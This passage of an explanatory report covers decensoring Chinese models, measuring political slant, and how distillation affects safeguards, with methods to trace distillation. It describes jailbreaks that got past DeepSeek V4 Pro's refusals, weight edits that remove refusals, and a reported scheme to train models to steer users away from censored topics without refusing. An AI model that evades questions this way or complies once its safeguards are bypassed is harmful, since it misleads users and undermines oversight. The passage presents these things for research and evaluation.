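A likely explanation is that retraining changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can erase small changes. If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.01, an original weight of 0.302 and a retrained weight of 0.304 both become 0.30, so the retraining has no effect on that weight. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) describes a similar case in which rounding undid much of a deliberate edit to one group of a model's weights. A developer therefore has to test the exact version its customers will use.

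### Other decensored versions of R1

Microsoft used far more data than Perplexity. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. The team turned search keywords into questions, translated them into several languages, and used R1 and Microsoft's own models to produce answers with reasoning. It also added 110,000 examples that teach a model to decline harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests.

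Microsoft's model, MAI-DS-R1, answered 99.3 percent of the 3,300 prompts, only about seven more prompts than R1 1776. Microsoft says this is 2.2 times R1's rate, which means R1 answered about 45 percent. An AI judge also rated, from 0 to 4, how well the answers addressed the questions, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1 1776 lost points for "templated responses" that were factual but sometimes beside the point. These ratings measure relevance, and Microsoft reported no separate measure of factual accuracy on political topics.

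Microsoft also reports in the model card for *MAI-DS-R1* that R1 1776 became significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, which conflicts with Perplexity's claim that decensoring left reasoning intact. Perplexity may have run different tests. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a rival's, but it had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in one Chinese-language test.

Microsoft's retraining removed one set of constraints but also added another, so MAI-DS-R1 refuses some requests that R1 accepts. When asked for the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", R1 wrote out a version of them, while MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds.

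The Spanish company Multiverse Computing made a version of R1 that is decensored and about 55 percent smaller. According to a November 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the company tested it on about 25 questions on restricted topics and had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate how censored the answers were. Multiverse reported that the answers were comparable to those of Western models. A test this small could easily miss gaps like those Rager and colleagues found in R1 1776.

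### Refusals and slanted answers

Developers have mostly measured refusals, but political censorship can take other forms. A model may refuse to discuss the Tiananmen protests. If it does answer, it may describe them as a riot that the government was right to put down, or give little information because its training text omitted the protests. Ending refusals fixes only the first problem and can expose the other two.

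One popular method edits a model's weights to weaken an internal signal that leads it to refuse, without teaching it anything new. Hobbyists publish many models edited this way and advertise them as "uncensored". Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, tested an edited and an original version of a recent Qwen model. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989, and the edited one refused none. But in its own voice, the edited model still used official Chinese names for the events, such as "political turmoil". When asked in Simplified characters, the script used in mainland China, it tended to agree both that the protests were a peaceful democracy movement and that they were a "counter-revolutionary riot".

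Ko also used 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status. One statement in each pair fits the position of Taiwan's government, whose official name for the state is the Republic of China, and the other fits Beijing's. The score is the average difference between the model's probabilities of saying yes to each:

$$S = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[P_i(\text{yes}\mid\text{Taiwan's position}) - P_i(\text{yes}\mid\text{Beijing's position})\Big]$$

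A model that always sides with Taiwan's government scores 1, and one that always sides with Beijing scores −1. Ko tested a model from the American company Nvidia in the same way.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Nvidia, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Nvidia, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |

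The edit moved Qwen toward Taiwan's position, so refusals and slant are not completely separate. But for the most direct statement, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the edited model still had a 77 percent probability of answering yes in Traditional Chinese, 98 percent in Simplified Chinese and 80 percent in English.

In Nvidia's model, the edit mostly made "yes" more likely regardless of the question. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of "yes" rose from 22 to 51 percent when the model was asked whether Taiwan is a country, but it also rose from 42 to 60 percent for one wording of the question of whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Someone who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed the model's position.

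In Nvidia's model, the choice of script had a larger effect than the edit, although the Simplified and Traditional versions of each question had the same words and meaning. This may be because Chinese web text about Taiwan uses different terms in each script. In Ko's survey of 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters. Any model that learns Chinese from the web can pick up this kind of slant, which doesn't take the form of a refusal that a developer could remove.

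Reasoning does not guarantee an honest answer either. R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which it reasoned and still gave the official position, writing that it had to convey the "One China principle" accurately. R1 failed all ten of the paper's test questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English, while an earlier DeepSeek chat model passed five of them in Chinese.

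### What censored models still know

If a model's weights already contain the facts it leaves out of its answers, a developer only needs to change how it answers. Otherwise, the developer has to supply the facts by training the model on new text or connecting it to a search engine.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models hold many facts they usually deny or omit. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tiananmen, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 26 percent of the facts before training on examples of honesty about unrelated matters and 73 percent afterward.

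The training examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. Those facts also did not need to come from a Western model, because examples written by censored Chinese models generally worked better than those written by Western models.

The models could also recognize many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truthfulness almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. This fits the finding that the original R1, when it answered, was often more accurate than the retrained version. For well-known topics, a developer may be able to draw on the original model's knowledge instead of importing new answers.

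There are two reasons not to apply the 73 percent figure more widely. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully, so its weights probably contained some information about the topics they chose. A model may contain much less about a local protest that censors erased from the web before anyone could collect the text. Also, no method the researchers tried eliminated every falsehood. The remaining 27 percent of facts could be missing from the weights or merely harder to elicit, and the experiment can't show which.

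Even ordinary training can change how honest a model is. Qwen became more truthful after training on a standard set of everyday questions and answers, but less truthful when DeepSeek wrote the answers to the same questions. This agrees with evidence from Conmy's Llama experiment that a teacher model's general answers can pass on its censorship.

Some Chinese models need this treatment less than others. A forum summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that models from Zhipu, Xiaomi and Moonshot scored high for honesty on the same questions, though Moonshot's showed some signs of censorship.

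### Whether further training removes a preference

Perplexity and Microsoft both relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests this was a sensible choice, though it studied American party politics instead of Chinese censorship. They trained 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. The copies ended up agreeing with Democrats on 0 to 99 percent of the questions where they sided with either party. The researchers then trained each copy further on a new mixture of answers to find out what it would take to bring the model back to an even split.

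With a second round of supervised training, every copy returned to an even split when 40 to 60 percent of the new answers were Democratic, almost regardless of how partisan it had been at the start. Preference optimization kept much more of the old preference. An evenly mixed set left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. When the training included reinforcement learning, some copies never reached an even split with any mixture. The sequence that kept most of the old preference was supervised training, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

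Supervised training, though, exaggerates any imbalance in its data, so a model trained on answers that mostly favor one party will favor that party even more heavily than the answers do. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering, as R1 does. But a company that corrects a pro-Beijing slant with answers that all lean the other way could overshoot.

A reversed preference is also less stable. Liu and colleagues partly undid the second round of training by scaling down the changes it had made to the weights. In models that this round had switched from one party to the other, 48 to 59 percent of the answers that matched the new preference reverted to the original party's. In models that had kept their original preference, at most 1 percent changed. Two models that give the same answers today can therefore react very differently to later changes. A decensored model resembles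 the ones that switched sides, which may help explain why compression was enough to bring back R1 1776's refusals, so a customer who retrains such a model for another purpose should repeat the political tests afterward.

### Who decides what is neutral

Liu and colleagues could define balance as agreeing equally often with two groups of voters, but an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and a false one have no such midpoint. For documented events, a developer can aim for accuracy and report any uncertainty. The official death toll usually cited is 241, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand, and a good answer would include that range.

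Taiwan's status is harder because the wording of a question can favor one side. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and spelled out the full name of the People's Republic, every model's score moved 0.10 to 0.33 points toward Taiwan's position on the scale from −1 to 1. Ko proposes using the constitution of the Republic of China as the common reference for factual questions. That would make tests more consistent, but Beijing rejects that constitution, and Ko acknowledges that the names are also debated within Taiwan.

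Scoring rules raise the same problem. Ko found that a family of Taiwan benchmarks, including Ko's own earlier one, listed declining to take sides as "soft censorship". Those rules also failed some answers that merely reported Beijing's claim or denied it. A developer who trained a model to pass such a test would be teaching it to take Taiwan's side rather than to be neutral, though some customers may want that.

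The company that does the last round of training decides how the model answers political questions, and often discloses little about how it made those decisions. Perplexity's experts chose the 300 topics, and nobody outside the company knows who wrote the answers. Lin warns that there is no neutral core to return to, so someone has to make these choices. An operator can also override the company's choice. A four-sentence instruction describing the Republic of China as a sovereign state raised the edited Qwen's score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Ko did not test an instruction asserting the opposite but expects it to work as well.

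Microsoft's published examples suggest what a new slant might look like. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, R1 praised the Chinese government's policies and listed no drawbacks. R1 1776 gave a general list of both, and cited China's one-child policy as an example of "historical misuse by authoritarian regimes". Microsoft's model also called the policy coercive and contrasted it with Scandinavia. Both answers are far more useful than R1's, and the coercion is well documented. But neither mentioned forced sterilization in democracies such as India or the United States, so a reader could conclude that only authoritarian states had used such coercion. A single question can't establish a pattern, and models not derived from Chinese ones might have chosen the same examples.

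American models may also differ in how readily they criticize China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models will assist with political influence campaigns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of requests involving claims critical of China and 70 percent of those involving benign claims. The paper takes this as evidence that the model has no special filter for Chinese topics, which seems right. The result is a reason to check such a model's answers about China for slant before using it to write replacement answers, though it does not show that the answers are slanted.

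The tests described so far would probably miss an American slant, because nearly all of them used American models as judges or references. A better check would adapt CTGT's paired questions to ask a decensored model about similar abuses in China and elsewhere. If the model condemned China's abuses more harshly than the record justified, the retraining would have replaced one bias with another. Neither Perplexity's nor Microsoft's model card reports such a comparison.

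## What is dropped and added when an American model is distilled in China

American officials accuse Chinese developers of copying an American model's abilities without its safeguards and political neutrality. The accusers differ on whether the omission is intentional. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". ASIS International reports that he added that the campaigns can undo the mechanisms that keep models neutral and truth-seeking. Anthropic wrote only that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) is even more cautious, claiming that safeguards "do not necessarily transfer".

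A distilled model could lack a safeguard because the developer never collected answers that showed it, because the student model copied it badly, or because someone removed it on purpose. Experiments on models other than those in dispute have shown that refusals can be lost in the first two ways. There is little public evidence of deliberate removal.

### Safeguards missing from the collected answers

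The accused firms mostly sent technical requests of the kinds Claude seldom has reason to refuse. A developer that grades the answers would probably discard the occasional refusal as a failed task. American companies also rely partly on filters outside the model, and a student model can't learn how those filters work from answers to harmless requests.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested distillation using only harmless answers as training data. They put 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3-8B, at a cost of about $12. They then gave each model 50 harmful medical requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The fine-tuned Llama gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama before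 fine-tuning.

Meditron was a poor example of a safe teacher, since it answered two-thirds of the harmful requests itself. Comparing the student with the original Llama is more informative. After training on harmless medical answers, the student complied with 20 more of the 50 harmful requests than Llama had, an increase of 40 percentage points, so the training removed caution that Llama already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem in several model families, where distillation on harmless tasks made the students better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

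A Chinese developer could therefore weaken its own model's safeguards by training it on Claude's code. But earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data prepared by people can also weaken safeguards, so the effect doesn't require output from an American model or any other model.

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's caution from harmless answers. In Tang and Yen's study, training on correct science answers made student models more or less likely to risk harm, depending on the teacher. The students did not differ consistently on standard refusal tests, but their teachers had not differed on those tests either.

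### Refusals that students copy badly

Collecting refusals doesn't guarantee that a student model will learn them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small models safer by fine-tuning them on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

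None of the students became safer overall. Google's Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers to 5.0 percent of the prompts before training and 21.6 percent afterward. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7 to 8.3 percent. Llama-3-8B rose from 12.5 to 13.9 percent, a change too small to be statistically significant. The teacher's rate was 3.1 percent.

One likely cause is that o1-mini often didn't simply refuse. An AI judge classed 57 percent of its replies as plain refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject within acceptable limits. A small student may learn from these to discuss such subjects but not where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary replies, two of the three students became safer than before training.

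The students' school mathematics scores also fell by about 5 to 8 points, so the training may have damaged them more generally. A better method might preserve more. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher that researchers had altered to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. Its students learned the teacher's safety behavior without the excessive refusals. But a Chinese developer collecting Claude's answers lacks the token probabilities that this method needs.

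### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

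CAISI's safeguard test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also checked answers for misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated them in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

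CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using more questions. It found that the model's answers agreed, on average, with about 26 percent of party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7 percent in English. These figures can't be compared with V3.1's because the questions changed.

CAISI's (2026) main report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, though CAISI later included the model in safeguard tests for a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety organization FAR.AI ran their own tests of V4 Pro's safeguards. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but with jailbreaks they got it to comply at least 98 percent of the time. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged.

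Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at refusing harmful requests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten requests to turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, though CAISI stated no malicious purpose for these. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

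Moonshot's Kimi K3 likewise attempted to develop attacks when asked. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The two institutes turned off the American models' external filters to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show whose safeguards are stronger.

| Model tested | Harmful requests | Party narratives |
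|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 complied with 94% under a jailbreak (American models 8%) | V3.1: 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (American models 2–3%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No result | 7% in English, about 26% in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI: answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2; FAR.AI: 0% compliance with direct requests, 98–100% with jailbreaks | No result |
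| GLM-5.2 | Refused most malicious hacking requests but none of the exploit tasks | No result |
| Kimi K3 | Attempted the exploit tasks | No result |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The FAR.AI result makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's jailbreak finding as politics, though FAR.AI tested a later DeepSeek model.

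### How much of the gap distillation explains

CAISI's comparisons show that some Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, but not that distillation removed anything. That would require knowing how the Chinese model would have behaved without the American answers. Let $C$ be the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The gap between student and teacher then has two parts:

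$$C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{teacher}} = \big(C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{teacher}}\big) + \big(C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The first part existed before distillation, and only the second can be a result of it. In the two experiments with harmful requests, researchers tested the students before and after training, so both parts are known:

| Student | Teacher | Gap after training (points) | Gap before training | Change during training |
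|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | o1-mini | 10.8 | 9.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | o1-mini | 5.2 | 2.6 | +2.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | o1-mini | 18.5 | 1.9 | +16.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Meditron-7B | 20 | −20 | +40 |

Nearly all of Llama's final safety gap after learning from o1-mini was there from the start, so the final gap alone would make the loss from distillation look much larger than it was. With Meditron as the teacher, the final gap is only half as large as the loss. For DeepSeek's R1-0528, the gap with the American models is 94 − 8 = 86 points, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it was there before distillation and how much distillation added.

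Chinese companies may simply put less work into safeguards, and weak safety training would produce the same jailbreak results whether or not a company had distilled anything. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results by launch. This evidence is indirect, because companies may have tested more models privately and publishing a test doesn't make a model safer.

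Each company's own training also seems to contribute to the differences among Chinese models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, although American agencies accuse its developer, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation.

Part of the gap in the GLM-5.2 tests comes from their design. CAISI left the American models' external filters on and tested the Chinese models without any, because someone who downloads the weights gets no filters. This is a fair comparison of the products people can use, but it exaggerates the difference in what the models themselves learned.

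### Little sign of deliberate removal

DeepSeek and Z.ai probably did not set out to strip safeguards, since their models refuse many direct requests. China's national standard also requires providers of public services to test whether their models refuse prohibited questions. Some Chinese developers have tried to add protection. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

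Kratsios wrote that distillation allows deliberate stripping, but he did not document a case of it. People do deliberately remove refusals from open-weight models, using the kind of editing that Ko tested on Qwen. But anyone can do the same to OpenAI's open-weight models without distilling them. The better-supported concern is that a Chinese company might give an open-weight model dangerous abilities learned from a closed American one, and somebody else might then remove its refusals.

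Kratsios's claim about political neutrality has less support. It depends on American models being neutral to begin with. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites a 2024 study, *Hidden Persuaders*, which found that general-purpose models in English leaned toward the Democratic Party.

Training on an American model's answers also seems unlikely to make a model favor Beijing. In Conmy's experiment with Llama, adding a Google model's answers about China nearly eliminated the student's denials of documented facts. The slant that CAISI measured in Chinese models more likely comes from Chinese-language text and their developers' post-training, though an American model can also supply material for that post-training.

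### Using Claude to write politically safe material

In its February report, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to generate "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries" about dissidents, party leaders, authoritarianism and similar subjects. It thought the purpose was "likely" to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The wording is ambiguous, because an alternative to a query could be a safer question, a safer answer to the original question, or both. Suppose a user asks why the government imprisoned Liu Xiaobo. Claude might write a question about how criminal appeals work in China and answer it accurately. The developer could then train its model to give that answer to the original question, which would make the model more likely to change the subject when asked similar questions. The developer could also use preference optimization,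 marking the evasive answer as better than a frank one.

The student model would never see a refusal, and every sentence it learned could be true, so a test that counts refusals or checks only for false statements would miss the constraint. A Chinese company has a practical reason to train a model this way, because the national standard penalizes models that refuse too many questions about China's politics and history. Claude would have little reason to decline, since rewriting a question to make it less controversial is an ordinary editing task. If DeepSeek did this, it used Claude's helpfulness to train a Chinese constraint into its own model.

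Anthropic could see the requests but not what DeepSeek did with the answers, so the purpose can only be inferred. It didn't report how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of this kind. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's use of Claude as "quite small". The small amount matters less for censorship than for general ability, because in Naseh and colleagues' experiment 30 examples were enough to make a Qwen model censor nearly every question about Taiwan.

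It is unclear how much DeepSeek's models changed as a result. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused political questions at a high rate, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. If DeepSeek trained its models on evasive answers, these had not replaced its refusals. Chinese developers also don't need Claude to train censored models. Anthropic reported no such requests from Moonshot, yet CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

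### Military and surveillance uses

Anthropic and Just Security also warn that distilled abilities could reach China's military and security services. Cheung (2026) looked for evidence of this in dozens of Chinese papers published from 2024 to 2026. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published the review as *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

Several of the papers describe using American models to train other models. Members of a People's Liberation Army unit, possibly part of its Rocket Force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarize computer code about as well as GPT-3.5 does. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that training on them greatly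 improved their model. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content. That would use an American model to help control what people can say in China, as with DeepSeek's politically safe material.

Cheung acknowledges that most public security research seems to distill Chinese models instead. In one example, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank a security model to fit inside street cameras, where it could pick out faces in crowds in low light.

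The American teachers in the military papers are several generations old. Cheung attributes this to publication delays of one to two years and argues that China can now do at least what the papers describe. That is reasonable, but old papers don't show how much further the work has gone. Some of the papers describe prototypes or proposals, not systems in use. The review's footnotes also contain errors. The note for the Claude classifier cites a paper on attacks against military command systems, while what seems to be the right paper, on text classification, appears under a different number.

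Cheung also did not test whether any of these models had lost safeguards, writing only that the models "may not retain" them. A code summarizer or a face recognizer has few refusals to lose. OpenAI's policies restrict unapproved national security uses of its models, but that rule applies to customers, and a student model can't learn it from summaries of code.

Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts are better evidence of military demand than research papers are, but they don't show which of the systems' abilities came from American models.

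### How close Chinese and American models are

If Chinese models learned heavily from American ones, they might share some of their values as well as their skills. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared models' preferences in more than 400 international crisis scenarios. The models did not divide by country. DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2, but it was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o, which is made by OpenAI, one of the companies that accuse DeepSeek of distillation.

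Ozerov, who works for the AI testing company Vals AI, found a similar overlap on questions about China. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions and scored the answers from −1 for the least pro-China to +1 for the most. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked between Gemini 4 Argon and the French model Mistral Large 4. A South Korean model ranked among the Chinese ones. The scoring isn't neutral, since Ozerov judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective whether an answer favored the Chinese government, but he applied the same standard to every model.

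The ranking doesn't follow the amount of distillation that Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba and Moonshot than to Xiaomi, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were among the most pro-China models, far from Claude's end of the ranking. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in many other ways. Training on code and reasoning may also have little effect on how a model describes the Chinese government, especially if its developer adds political training later.

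Shared web text is a simpler explanation than distillation for much of the agreement between Chinese and American models. Developers in both countries pretrain on public text that includes the same English-language reporting on China and some of the same Chinese state media. Most models that Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. A Chinese company distilling Claude can't have caused this pattern in the American models. A 2026 study by Waight and colleagues also found that models tend to favor a country with little press freedom more when they answer in that country's language.

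The models' answers may also depend on who appears to be using them. Some models gave more favorable answers when Ozerov told them a company in mainland China was using them than when he named a company in the United States. Two models could therefore agree in one setting and disagree in another even if neither had learned from the other.

To separate these explanations, a developer would have to test one Chinese model before and after training it on Claude's answers, using the same questions and languages. If the answers passed on Claude's values, the model should shift more toward Claude than toward Gemini or GPT. A control model trained on a Chinese teacher's answers to the same prompts would show how much of the shift came from the training itself.

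## Tracing which model another was distilled from

Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for evidence of a model's origin in the model itself. If they have the weights of two models, they can show almost beyond doubt that one is a retrained version of the other. Distillation is harder to trace because it copies no weights. A team led from Berkeley identified the teacher for all 26 models in its main tests, each time from a short list that included the teacher. The method is less reliable when the teacher may be missing from the list, and the team could not determine with it whether DeepSeek-R1 learned from OpenAI's o1.

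### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. But further training leaves each unit in its place, so the 500th unit of a retrained model still resembles the 500th unit of the original. Two models that started from separate random weights do not match unit by unit in this way.

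Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this. They take the same weight matrix from both models, compare every row of one with every row of the other, and pair up the rows to make the total similarity as high as possible. They then check whether the pairs are in the original order, using the rank correlation

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

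where $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, all the distances are zero and $r$ is 1. If a layer had four units and their partners were in positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances would add up to 10 and $r$ would be 0. With thousands of units, even a small positive $r$ is very unlikely to arise by chance.

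Among 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of those models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral derived from Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units after retraining, so Zhu and colleagues wrote a second version that first lines up the units by how they respond to the same text. The second version gives no exact error rate, but it still worked after they retrained whole layers from scratch.

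Such a test could establish that a Japanese company's model began as Qwen. It can't detect distillation, because a student trained on another model's answers still has its own starting weights, and Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. Outsiders also have no access to the weights of Claude or GPT.

### Comparing outputs

An investigator without access to the models' weights can compare their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test measures that rate with a set of control models and checks whether the suspected pair agrees significantly more often. This works for retrained models because retraining usually changes a model only slightly. A distilled student may start from a completely different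 model, so raw agreement is a poor test of distillation.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get around this by measuring how a student changed. They need an earlier version of the student, called the reference, from before the suspected distillation. They put some 200 public questions to each candidate teacher and measure how well the student and the reference predict the answers. For teacher $k$'s answer to question $i$, the score is

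$$f_{k,i} = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the reference's and the student's losses on that answer, meaning the average negative log-probability per token. A high score means that the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's writing.

In a hypothetical example, the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.20 in the reference to 0.90 in the student, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.70 to 0.65. The student still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes in a plain style that any model can easily predict. But the method identifies A as the teacher because its score, the drop in loss, is 0.30, compared with 0.05 for B. In the team's controlled tests, the student's loss alone never identified two of the three teachers.

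For those tests, the researchers trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 1,000 answers each from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students whose mathematics improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It still did so when the training questions were about mathematics and the test questions were about programming. In one run, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

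The team also tested seven models that it had not trained itself. All seven had been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, six of them by DeepSeek. The method picked R1 from ten candidates every time.

The investigator needs only text answers from the candidate teachers, so they can include closed models such as Claude and o1. For the student, the investigator needs token probabilities, which anyone can compute if the model is open-weight. The method therefore suits the accusations against Chinese companies, which mostly involve closed American teachers and open-weight Chinese students.

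However, the method failed for all seven models when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious obstacle because American companies usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' full reasoning and could run a better test than an outsider, but others would then have to trust the accuser's evidence.

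Unusual instructions to the teacher also make it harder to identify. When the teacher had answered in a special format unknown to the investigators, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers first raised that number to three.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

Picking the best match from a list always produces a name, even if the student never learned from any of the candidates. To allow for this, Rawat and colleagues look at the margin between the two highest average scores:

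$$\delta = \bar f_{\text{first}} - \bar f_{\text{second}}$$

A true teacher should score well above the other candidates. The method reports distillation only if the top candidate's margin is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions and both sets point to the same teacher. The researchers set the threshold using models whose history they knew, then tested it on models they hadn't used to set it. They ran each test once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it.

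| Models left out when setting the threshold | Threshold alone correct | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher named when the true one was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student, controlled tests | 63 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| All students of one teacher, controlled tests | 46 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| One student of R1, outside models | 26 of 28 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The method rarely produces a false accusation if the researchers have already seen other students of the same teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, it produced five in 19 cases, which is too many for a lawsuit or a sanctions decision. It also missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3, a teacher that doesn't write out long reasoning and leaves a fainter trace. A new American model would usually be an unfamiliar teacher, because outside investigators would have no known students of it to calibrate on.

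### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

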